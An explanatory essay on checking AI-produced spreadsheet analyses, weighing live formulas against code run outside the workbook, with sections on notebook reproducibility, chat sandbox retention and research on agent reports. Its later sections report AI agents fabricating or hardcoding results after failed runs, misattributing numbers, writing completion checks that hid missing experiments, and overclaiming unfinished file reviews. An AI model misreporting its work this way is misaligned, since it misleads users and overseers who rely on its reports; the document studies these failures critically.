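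intended change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

calculated change = (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet always calculates half the intended change. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended result is 10 / 105, or about 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gives 10 / 210, or about 4.8 percent. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the model's measure of volatility and lowered VaR. The error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also used a different method and had other flaws.

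The task force did not make clear whether the division was in a cell formula or in code attached to the workbook, and it reported frequent changes to both. Either way, the instruction was in a spreadsheet that people at the bank could open and read. This made checking possible but did not ensure it, and the bank used the model for months before it found the problem.

Excel's tracing commands probably wouldn't have caught the mistake, although a commenter on Kwak's article wrote that they easily would have. The correct and incorrect divisions use the same two cells, so Trace Precedents draws the same arrows for both. A reviewer would have had to read the operation and know that the modeller intended an average. A reviewer could also have found the mistake with the kind of test that ICAEW recommends, which is to predict how a result should respond to a change in the inputs, make the change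 and compare. Entering 100 and 110 would have been enough. JPMorgan could have run this test only because it had a live calculation.

The people involved also had reasons not to look for the error. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email in which a trader told the modeller to "keep the pressure on our friends" who were reviewing the model. Kwak argued that the bank would have caught an error that made the VaR too high, because it would have kept the office from placing such large bets and its quantitative analysts would have inspected the model to find out why. The actual error halved the VaR, which suited the traders. The U.S. Senate investigators found no evidence that the bank's model reviewers asked at the time why the new results were so low.

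## What code run outside the workbook can do, and what record it leaves

JPMorgan's staff could have tested their faulty spreadsheet because it still contained the calculation. According to premise 2 of the argument against fixed results, someone checking a pasted value can't test it this way because they don't have access to the computation. One objection is that the assistant wrote a program to get the value, and a program can be a fuller record than a sheet of formulas.

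A live total doesn't show that someone deleted Baker's row, but the Python program has a line that excludes it. People also often sort records, remove duplicates, correct misspelt names and merge files by hand in a workbook, whereas a script contains an instruction for each step. For this kind of data preparation the objection is right, provided that someone has kept the script and everything it needs to run.

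### What a replay needs

To replay an analysis, a reviewer needs six things:

| Needed | Why it matters | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| The code as run | It contains the filter on account type | The user copies the 500 and deletes the chat |
| The exact input data | Correcting C6 changes the answer from 500 to 600 | Someone edits the file after uploading it, and the uploaded copy expires |
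| Library versions | A new version of pandas may read dates or blank cells differently | Nobody wrote down which versions were installed |
| The random seed, a number that fixes a generator's sequence of random numbers | Without it, a simulation gives a new answer each time | The code never set one |
| The order of execution | The filter has to run before the sum | Steps ran in a different order from the one on the page |
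| State left by earlier steps | The last line uses `paid`, which an earlier line created | The session ends and its memory is cleared |

A live formula meets most of these needs automatically. The data is usually in the same file, Excel works out the order of calculation from the dependency graph, and a formula can't use a value from a cell that someone has since emptied. Excel in effect reruns the calculation whenever an input changes.

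Edits made after the upload are easy to overlook because the corrected file on the user's computer is still called `sales.xlsx`, the same name the program in the chat uses. A colleague who runs the program on the corrected file gets 600 and may conclude that the assistant made a mistake. The colleague can confirm that 500 was right for the original data only by checking the uploaded copy.

Leftover state is harder to see. *Plainbook* (2026) gives an example from notebooks like the one ChatGPT uses, where code is divided into blocks that are also called cells. If someone runs a cell that creates variables and then deletes the cell, the variables still exist. Suppose one cell loads the sales table, another removes the trial rows and a third prints total revenue, 1,500. If the user deletes the middle cell, the saved notebook still shows 1,500, but a fresh run prints 2,000. *FlowBook* (2026)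 calls such a notebook "output inconsistent" and notes that standard Jupyter gives no warning. If the last cell printed revenue per customer instead, the fresh run would give 2,000 / 4 = 500, the same as the saved output, so even a replay would miss the problem.

A complete log of a chat assistant's code lists the steps in the order they ran, which avoids part of this problem. But a user who copies only the last block may find that it refers to a table created three messages earlier.

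### What the chat products keep

OpenAI and Anthropic also provide sandboxes to developers building their own products, and they document these in more detail than the ones in their chat apps. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards the container's files and anything Python held in memory, and the developer can't recover them. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and keep the data on their own systems.

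Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes containers that last 30 days, though each request starts a new one unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one. The developer receives the commands Claude ran and their output, which make up most of a trace. The developer can receive files only if Claude puts them in a particular output folder, and anything saved elsewhere stays in the container. Anthropic gives the Python version as 3.11 but lists libraries such as pandas without version numbers, so the code would have to print them.

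The chat apps have different retention rules. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that ordinary chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy removes them. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT automatically saves uploaded and created files. This is evidence against the common complaint that the input disappears when the session ends. But ChatGPT does not save files uploaded in a Temporary Chat, and in Enterprise accounts some files outside the Library can expire after 48 hours.

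The Library is separate from the chats, so deleting a chat leaves its saved files in place. Someone who clears out old conversations can keep the uploaded data and the finished spreadsheet but lose the code that made the spreadsheet from the data, and OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat.

In Claude's chat app, users can download the files Claude creates throughout the conversation, but sharing the record of what it did in the sandbox is harder. On its Free, Pro and Max plans, Anthropic has disabled public sharing of conversations that include files made in the sandbox, so users can't give an outside reviewer a public link. Anthropic describes this as a security measure, which is reasonable, but it also makes it harder for the reviewer to see the code. If network access is on, Claude can install packages, and the versions it gets may depend on when it installs them.

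Google's *Export responses from Gemini Apps* describes a more direct way to take the code elsewhere, a command that saves Python code from a Gemini answer as a notebook in Colab, Google's online notebook service. The command doesn't work for Workspace accounts, which employers and schools provide, although their users may have the most need to show their work to others. Google Sheets has a "Show code" button for the code behind an output.

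### Saved notebooks that no longer run

For years, scientists have used Jupyter notebooks to keep code, results and explanation in one file. Many have published their notebooks, so other researchers could test how often the saved code reproduces the saved results.

Computational notebooks rarely give the same results when they are rerun. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of more than 800,000 general-purpose notebooks in which 24 percent ran to the end and 4 percent gave the same results. Execution order was part of the reason. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that when researchers returned to one large collection and tried different cell orders, the share they could reproduce rose from 4.90 to 15.04 percent.

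Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, counted how many notebooks dropped out at each stage of an automated rerun:

| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the packages they needed | 15,817 |
| All listed packages could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

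Only about 8 percent of the notebooks with installable packages reproduced their results, but 73 percent of the 1,203 that ran to the end did. Most failures were therefore crashes. A crash is better for a reviewer than a wrong number because nobody can mistake it for a confirmation. A reviewer can also still read code that no longer runs and see, for example, whether it excluded trial accounts.

Rebuilding the software environment often isn't enough to make a notebook run or reproduce its results. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) took 443 notebooks from the earlier collection and automatically built a container for each project, guessing unlisted packages from the code. This fixed installation errors in 64 of 96 projects, but only 59 notebooks ran without errors, and 15 (3.4 percent) matched the original in every cell. Fixing the installation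 errors exposed others, with 172 notebooks stopping because of a missing module and 93 because of a missing data file. The test was hard because it used Python 3.10 to run code written for versions as old as Python 2.7.

People did little better than the automated system. Kashiwa and colleagues tried to run 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, and spent up to an hour on errors that remained after the software was set up. In this small sample, two notebooks were fully reproducible, two were undecided and 15 failed. Four of the failures were due to missing modules or incompatible packages. In the other 11, the researchers had the code but data files were missing.

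Strangers were trying to run these notebooks, sometimes years after they were written. Code from a chat assistant is easier to rerun at first, because it has just run in a standard environment on a file the user has. It can quickly lose this advantage if the user saves only the code.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents for 100 software projects each and told them to make the projects "100% reproducible". In a clean environment, 68.3 percent of all the projects and 89.2 percent of the Python projects ran as delivered. The projects typically listed three packages but used an average of 37 when running. An installer fetches most of the extra packages automatically, but any of them may change in a later version. The agents used models from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

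### Why asking again is not a replay

Losing the code would matter less if asking the same question again produced the same program. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested this with records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They asked six models to combine twelve yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates, fit a regression and draw a chart. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

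Identical requests often led to different estimates, even at temperature zero. The models made different choices when preparing the data, such as which files to include, how to order tied records and what to do with missing values. The regression slope varied in size and even in sign, although most runs showed no statistically significant relationship. The models in this test wrote their code without seeing its output or revising it, whereas agents can normally do both.

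Agents can also reach different conclusions when they analyze the same data more than once. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), researchers ran agents three times on each of a set of simulated financial datasets. With three of the models, all three runs reached the same yes-or-no conclusion for 70 to 85 percent of the datasets. With a fourth, Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed for 45 percent of the datasets with no real effect and 15 percent of those with a weak one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, but the researchers deliberately varied the model and the wording of the prompt.

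Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times to see how much the answer depends on such choices. That is good advice, but a new run can't show what the first one did. If the first program counted Baker as a paying customer and nobody saved its code, a second program that leaves Baker out doesn't reveal the error.

For the same reason, an agent's code can't replace a trace of what it did in a particular run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83 percent (20 of 24) released code, but only 38 percent (9 of 24) released random seeds or execution traces. A reviewer who has only the code can start a new run, but it may take a different path from the original. One person did the main classification of the systems from public materials, and the researchers did not test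 whether the released code worked. The survey also covered research systems rather than office assistants, so its percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

### What separate code does better

A program can handle more data than a worksheet, which is limited to 1,048,576 rows. OpenAI lets developers choose containers with up to 64 GB of memory. Chat apps limit this benefit by capping upload sizes. ChatGPT accepts spreadsheets of up to about 50 MB, Claude accepts files of up to 30 MB and, according to Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*, Gemini accepts most files of up to 100 MB. Agents such as Claude Code benefit more because they can read large files where they are already stored.

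Code also gives access to better statistical methods. Anthropic's containers include statsmodels and scikit-learn, two Python libraries for fitting models to data. Excel can fit a straight line with an ordinary formula, but predicting whether a trial customer will start paying usually calls for logistic regression, in which the computer searches for the coefficients that best fit the data. An Excel user can run that search with Solver, which tries different values and leaves the best ones in the cells as fixed numbers. Solver does the same for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. In these cases, working inside the workbook also leaves fixed values rather than formulas, whereas a script contains the instructions for the search.

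A script can include its own tests. The following one checks that changing a trial customer's spending has no effect on revenue per paying customer:

```python
def revenue_per_customer(df):
    paid = df[df["Account type"] == "paid"]
    return paid["Amount"].sum() / paid["Customer"].nunique()

changed = df.copy()
changed.loc[changed["Account type"] == "trial", "Amount"] = 9999
assert revenue_per_customer(changed) == revenue_per_customer(df)
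```

The last line stops the program if the two results differ. It would have caught the error of the assistant that used all six rows and got 500 by luck, because that computation gives 11,499 / 4, or about 2,875, when Baker's amount is 9,999. A spreadsheet user can run the same test by typing 9999 into C4, looking at F4 and then restoring the old value, but must remember to repeat it after every change, and the workbook may contain no sign that anyone did. The Python test runs every time the script does, and a reviewer can see what it covers.

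### Ten thousand trials of 36 months

Simulations show the advantage most clearly. Suppose a business has monthly revenue of 1,500 and expects it to change each month by a random percentage, with an average of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The business wants to know how likely revenue is to be below 1,500 after three years. A simulation draws 36 random changes, applies them in sequence and records the final revenue. It repeats this 10,000 times, then estimates the probability as the share of trials that end below 1,500.

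In a workbook with a row for each trial and a column for each month, this takes 10,000 × 36 = 360,000 formulas such as `=B2*(1+NORM.INV(RAND(),0.01,0.05))`. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(seed=42)
growth = rng.normal(0.01, 0.05, size=(10_000, 36))
final = 1500 * (1 + growth).prod(axis=1)
print(np.__version__, (final < 1500).mean())
```

Both methods give a probability of about 14.6 percent, but the workbook's answer keeps changing. Microsoft's *RAND function* explains that RAND returns a new number every time Excel calculates the sheet. RAND takes no arguments, so the user can't give it a seed. The typical random error of the estimate is √(0.146 × 0.854 / 10,000), or about 0.35 percentage points. A manager might read 14.3 percent in a report, open the workbook and find 14.9, and be unable to tell whether the difference is due to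 chance or a changed formula.

To keep a random number, Microsoft suggests pressing F9 while entering the formula, which replaces the formula with a fixed number. Making the simulation repeatable therefore means storing its random numbers as values. A careful modeller could store 360,000 of them on one sheet and calculate everything else with live formulas. The simulation would then be repeatable, but readers couldn't see how the modeller had drawn the numbers, and they would still have a very large grid of formulas to check.

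The Python program gives the same answer each time because its seed is fixed at 42. The seed doesn't make the estimate more accurate, since another seed would give a slightly different and equally good one. An exact replay also requires knowing the version of NumPy, the library that draws the random numbers. NumPy used to guarantee that a seed would produce the same sequence in every version. *NEP 19* proposed relaxing that guarantee because it had made it very difficult to adopt faster or more accurate algorithms, and NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now allows changes to the sequence, with caution. The program therefore prints the NumPy version next to the result. A reviewer who has the code and that version number can reproduce the estimate without a data file, since the assumptions are in the code.

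### How much of premise 2 survives

Access to the computation depends on who is checking and when. The user who asked for the 500 can normally open the chat and read the code the same day, so premise 2 is false for them. It becomes true if they delete the chat, and partly true if the uploaded file is gone, because they can then read the code but not rerun it. For a colleague who receives a workbook with a bare 500 in F4, premise 2 is true from the start unless the sender includes the code.

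Premise 2 therefore correctly describes what often happens to the record, but it is not a valid objection to running code outside the workbook. The problem arises when someone discards the code and data or passes on the result without them. A reviewer can check more when an assistant returns the 500 with its five lines of Python and the file it read than when a user deletes Baker's row by hand and writes a live formula underneath.

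## Whether the assistant's summary matches what it computed

A colleague who receives the result 500 without the code behind it may still get the assistant's summary: "I excluded trial accounts, added up the remaining payments and divided by the number of customers." According to premise 3 of the argument against fixed results, such a summary can't replace a record of the computation. This premise matters in practice only if summaries sometimes differ from what the assistant did in ways a reader wouldn't notice.

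A summary can fail the reader in four ways:

| Failure | What the assistant tells the user | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Revenue per paying customer is 480" | A program that crashed, and no run that produced 480 |
| Misattribution | "Revenue per paying customer is 300" | 500 as revenue per paying customer, and 300 as the average payment |
| Omitted step | "I excluded trial accounts and got 500" | A program with no filter on account type |
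| Wrong method, faithfully described | "I divided paid revenue by the number of payments and got 300" | Exactly that calculation |

A careful reader can catch the wrong divisor from the summary alone, because the assistant described it accurately. The other three summaries sound right, so a reader needs the record to check them, or at least the data and time to redo the calculation.

### Invented results

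Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks for *MLR-Bench* and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight, the agent reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. The execution logs often showed that an experiment had failed to run and the agent had generated simulated numbers instead. It did this even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results.

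Human reviewers, who mostly read the finished papers, caught some of these inventions because the values were implausible. One paper gave 0.65 for random sampling, where the reviewer expected about 0.5. An automated judge that could also read the code and logs caught more.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) reports the same behaviour in physics. Each of its 30 tasks required an agent to read a published paper, write code for its method from scratch and reproduce its results as data files. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation and then hit an error, a calculation that would not converge or a very slow run. It then filled the files with hardcoded values, hand-fitted curves or the output of a simplified formula instead of finding the cause. One task called for DMRG, a method of simulating quantum systems. The agent's code had most of the expected parts, but the scripts that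 produced the data for the figures used exponential decay formulas with hardcoded constants instead of the simulation.

The substitution was hard to detect from the finished files, which had the required format and contained plausible numbers, although some of the agent's DMRG values were wrong by orders of magnitude. Qiu and colleagues could detect it because physicists had already reproduced every paper, so the grading program had correct data and working code for comparison. Someone who asks an assistant for a value that nobody knows yet has no such reference, and would need the code to discover that the answer did not come from the simulation.

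### Real numbers in the wrong place

An assistant can also report a number that it computed for something else. The best evidence on this comes from the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each agent ran experiments and wrote a paper on each problem, for a total of 135 papers. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then compared the papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 papers failed its integrity check.

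In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the agents had invented their numbers or misreported real ones. Papers failed 52 percent of the judge's checks on whether the text matched the code and 38 percent of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1 percent of those for hardcoded values. In one paper, the agent claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

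They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the passage from the paper and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files. A number counted as traceable if a file contained that value for the same quantity, experiment and model.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value appears in the files only as something else | 47 |
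| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, for example a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 (89 percent) appeared somewhere in the agent's files. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but the value came from a baseline run. Others presented a standard deviation as an error rate, or the result of a single run as the average of three.

The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had approved, so 53 out of 211 is not the error rate for these papers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81 percent of unsupported results fell in the "wrong source" category. Their corrected figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results lacked support.

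They conclude that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark and that numbers with no source are the minority. The evidence for that split is weaker than it looks, because an invented number would often match an unrelated entry in the agent's files and receive the "wrong source" label. When they altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88 percent of the altered values still matched something in the files. For instance, one agent reported a computing overhead of 1.57, and the matching 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds. The baseline score and the single run look like real misattribution, but the label alone can't establish how many of the 47 numbers were misattributed.

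The same finding means checkers can't verify a reported number just by searching the files for it. In the sales table, 500 appears in C4 and C6 as the amounts for Baker and Diaz, so an assistant that made up a revenue per customer of 500 would pass this check. In the labelled sample, this kind of search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which uses no language model. It finds entries that round to the reported number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

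score = (words in common) / √(distinct words in either × words around the number)

Suppose a program saves `revenue_paying_customer: 500.0` and the assistant reports that revenue per paying customer is 500.0. The checker ignores "per", and the other three words all match, so the score is 3 / √(3 × 3) = 1. Diaz's payment has the labels "Amount", "Diaz" and "paid", so it scores 0. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 499.8 and 500.2. It certifies 500.0 only if that number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered number.

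Annotators judged that 78 (92 percent) of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable. But the checker certified only about 23 percent of the results in papers set aside for testing, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a result, not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. In a comparison on 129 results, 52 numbers were accepted by both Claude and the checker, and 51 of those were traceable.

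The checker finds misattributed numbers but doesn't prevent them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest preventing them by having agents insert numbers into reports directly from the result files, much as a live formula does in a workbook, but they did not test this. Their percentages may not carry over to a short analysis of a sales file, because the evidence comes from long scientific papers and two members of the research team did all the labelling.

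### Steps that the code leaves out

Lee and colleagues' judge found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 papers. One case shows how an agent's own verification can repeat its mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

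An agent can also describe a method correctly and then program it wrongly, so a reader who judged the work by the explanation would overrate it. In one PRBench task, the agent explained the equations for electrons escaping from atoms in a strong laser field, but reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the main escape routes. Such programs often ran without an error message. The best agent Qiu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the methods, 43 percent for code and 21 percent for the accuracy of its data.

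Misleading reports also occur in everyday work, not only on the hard tasks in these benchmarks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37 percent), at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond them. They separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69 percent overstated success and 8 percent credited work or evidence to the wrong source.

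The agents that made false claims had often done real work. One ran a formatting checker and reported "All clean", but it had filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and a later run found an error. Another added four to-do items to the existing six and reported a total of 14. When the user asked about the jump, the agent listed the files and corrected the total to ten.

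### Why an explanation need not describe the computation

If a user asks "How did you get 500?" while the program and its output are still in the conversation, the model can describe them accurately, but its description isn't guaranteed to match the code. If the program is no longer there, the model can still describe a plausible method that leads to 500.

An outsider can compare a model's explanation with the code it wrote, but there is no code to compare when the model makes a judgement itself, for example by sorting customer complaints into categories. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of an answer comes from a further computation, which starts from the answer already given. That computation may never use the information inside the model that led to the answer. Reading more explanations can't show whether it did. If the model never mentions a factor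 known to have changed its answer, the computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the factor or used it without naming it.

Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which persuades people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect measures that can give different results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may explain itself differently when given the same input twice, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers worse.

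A model's explanations can still help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked language models to predict how another model would behave. For the best-performing models, seeing the other model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were very misleading, including one from Claude Opus 4.5 about whether to swerve in a dilemma with pedestrians. So an explanation can improve a reader's guess about how a model sorts complaints without being reliable for any particular complaint.

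### When the side pane and the sheet disagree

An assistant that works inside the workbook also writes a summary, which can be wrong in the same ways. In 2025, Office Watch's *What Excel Agent Mode Can (and Can’t) Do* tested a preview of Microsoft's editing agent. The reviewer asked for a mortgage calculator that compared monthly payments with payments every four weeks. The agent filled much of the sheet with `#VALUE` errors, which Excel displays when a formula can't use one of its inputs. The side pane gave monthly figures for total interest and total paid, but the sheet's monthly summary showed errors for both. The pane also had a "Verification" section and another reporting that the work was complete.

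This was one test of an early preview, so it doesn't show how often current products fail this way, but it does show that an agent can work in the grid and still give an inaccurate summary. The reviewer noticed the discrepancy because the failed formulas were visible in the sheet. If the agent had put only its reported totals into the sheet, as pasted values, nothing there would have contradicted the summary in the pane.

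### Whether newer models report more honestly

Much of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced, and newer models seem to do better. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's own safety report on Claude Fable 5, gives that model a dishonesty rate of 4.6 percent in code summaries, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, which uses no model, also certified 76 percent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8 to 17 percent from the other agents.

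The strongest contrary evidence comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. A report on an incomplete review counted as misleading if the agent claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. Across twelve models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and 80.4 percent of the reports on those runs were misleading. These are the results for the Claude and GPT models:

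| Model | Runs that opened every file | Misleading reports among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 36 of 61 (59%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 40 of 53 (75%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 of 100 | 75 of 78 (96%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 100 | 74 of 82 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 of 100 | 56 of 59 (95%) |

Within each company's range, more capable models were no more likely to admit that a review was incomplete. Before the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this explanation for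 the false claims.

Claude Fable 5 did well on Anthropic's measure and badly on this one, so a low rate of dishonest summaries on one kind of task is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Smyth and colleagues designed their file collections to demand thorough reading, which probably raised the failure rates, and they did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Honesty has also not improved steadily across models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to lie. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no consistent benefit from size once models were past a modest level of ability.

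Even GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers, so newer models have weakened premise 3 but not refuted it. A low error rate justifies more trust in summaries on average, but readers can't use it to identify which summaries are wrong.

### What a summary is still good for

A summary gives a reviewer specific claims to test. After reading "I excluded trial accounts," the reviewer can look for a filter on account type, and after reading "divided by the number of customers," can check whether the program counts Adams once or twice.

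Yang and colleagues built an automated version of this procedure. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in an agent's report and compare each one with the record of the agent's work. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They also gave the same model the same records, which both methods depended on, and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

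Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed its targets and performed worse on three further materials. It wrote its paper around those results, so a reader could learn from the agent's own account that the work fell short of the assignment.

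An accurate description of a wrong method can help readers catch the error. If the assistant writes that it divided by the number of payments, a manager who can't read Python can still point out that the question was about customers.

A reviewer without the code can redo the calculation as described and get 500. That confirms the figure, but it doesn't show that the assistant did the calculation it described, because including Baker also gives 500.

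## How people check an analysis made by AI

A complete record of a computation helps only readers who can find mistakes in it. Premise 4 of the argument against fixed results is that the people who must check the work read spreadsheet cells more easily than code. If so, a colleague might notice that a formula counts payments instead of customers, but miss the same mistake in a Python program.

### How many errors people find in cells

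Researchers began testing how well people check spreadsheets in the early 1990s, long before AI assistants. They typically plant errors in a spreadsheet, ask people to inspect it, and count how many errors each person finds. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviewed nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Participants found 60 percent of the errors on average, even though they could see the formulas and knew they were looking for mistakes.

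Some errors are much harder to find than others. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37 percent. These are some of the results:

| Planted error | Participants who found it |
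|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of the reference C25 | 55% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| The data contains a typing error | 32% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% |

The 25 is a fixed value inside a formula, and almost half of the participants missed it.

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets that students had built from a written description of a company's finances. The students had made 97 errors, and other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 54 of them (56 percent). When the builder had planned the right calculation but entered it wrongly, inspectors found 11 of 16 errors (69 percent). When the plan itself was wrong, they found 39 of 81 (48 percent). Dividing revenue by the number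 of payments instead of the number of customers is a planning error. The formula does what its maker intended, so a reader has to know what the question was to notice the mistake.

Practice in checking spreadsheets improves speed more than accuracy. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than others but found no more errors. Groups find more errors than individuals, but *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) estimates that even a group checking cell by cell catches only about 80 percent. Aurigemma and Panko put the time for a commercial inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five. Few people would spend that long checking an analysis that an AI assistant produced in two minutes.

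Error detection rates are no higher for code than for spreadsheets. Panko reports that a single inspector finds 20 to 40 percent of the errors in a program, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 40 to 60 percent for programs and 50 to 60 percent for spreadsheets. This seems to favour premise 4, but the inspectors, material and errors all differed between the two kinds of experiment, so the gap may not be due to the difference between spreadsheets and code.

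### From the procedure to the data

In 2023, Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company check an AI assistant's work (*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, 2024). Half of the analysts worked mainly in spreadsheets, six mainly in code, and only one had never programmed.

The researchers prepared ten analyses by Code Interpreter, an early version of ChatGPT's data analysis feature, and eight contained errors. One was supposed to count how many different products customers had returned, but the program counted units. Each analyst checked between one and four analyses. They could read the assistant's explanation and Python code, and could sort and filter the original data, the result and the intermediate tables, which showed the data after each major step. They could not ask the assistant further questions.

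In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts started with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, an analyst had noticed a possible problem but not yet reached a verdict. On 17 of these, the analyst next concentrated on the data, asking whether it made sense.

One task was to find the five top-rated Nivea products. The program selected only the brand "Nivea", which left out products listed under "Nivea Men". This error is not obvious from the code unless the reader knows that the second brand exists. One analyst noticed that the result included products with ratings below 5, even though more than five products in the original table had the top rating of 5. The analyst then used the intermediate tables and the code to find where the missing products had been dropped.

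Intermediate tables help because they divide a long calculation into steps that a reader can check separately. In the sales example, the table after the first step would contain five rows. A reader could see that Baker was gone and that Adams and Diaz each appeared twice, so the next step should count three customers. Without this table, a reader would have to imagine it from the code or, if given only the 500, would have nothing to compare that number with. Participants in Gu and colleagues' study used intermediate tables about as often as the original data and the results.

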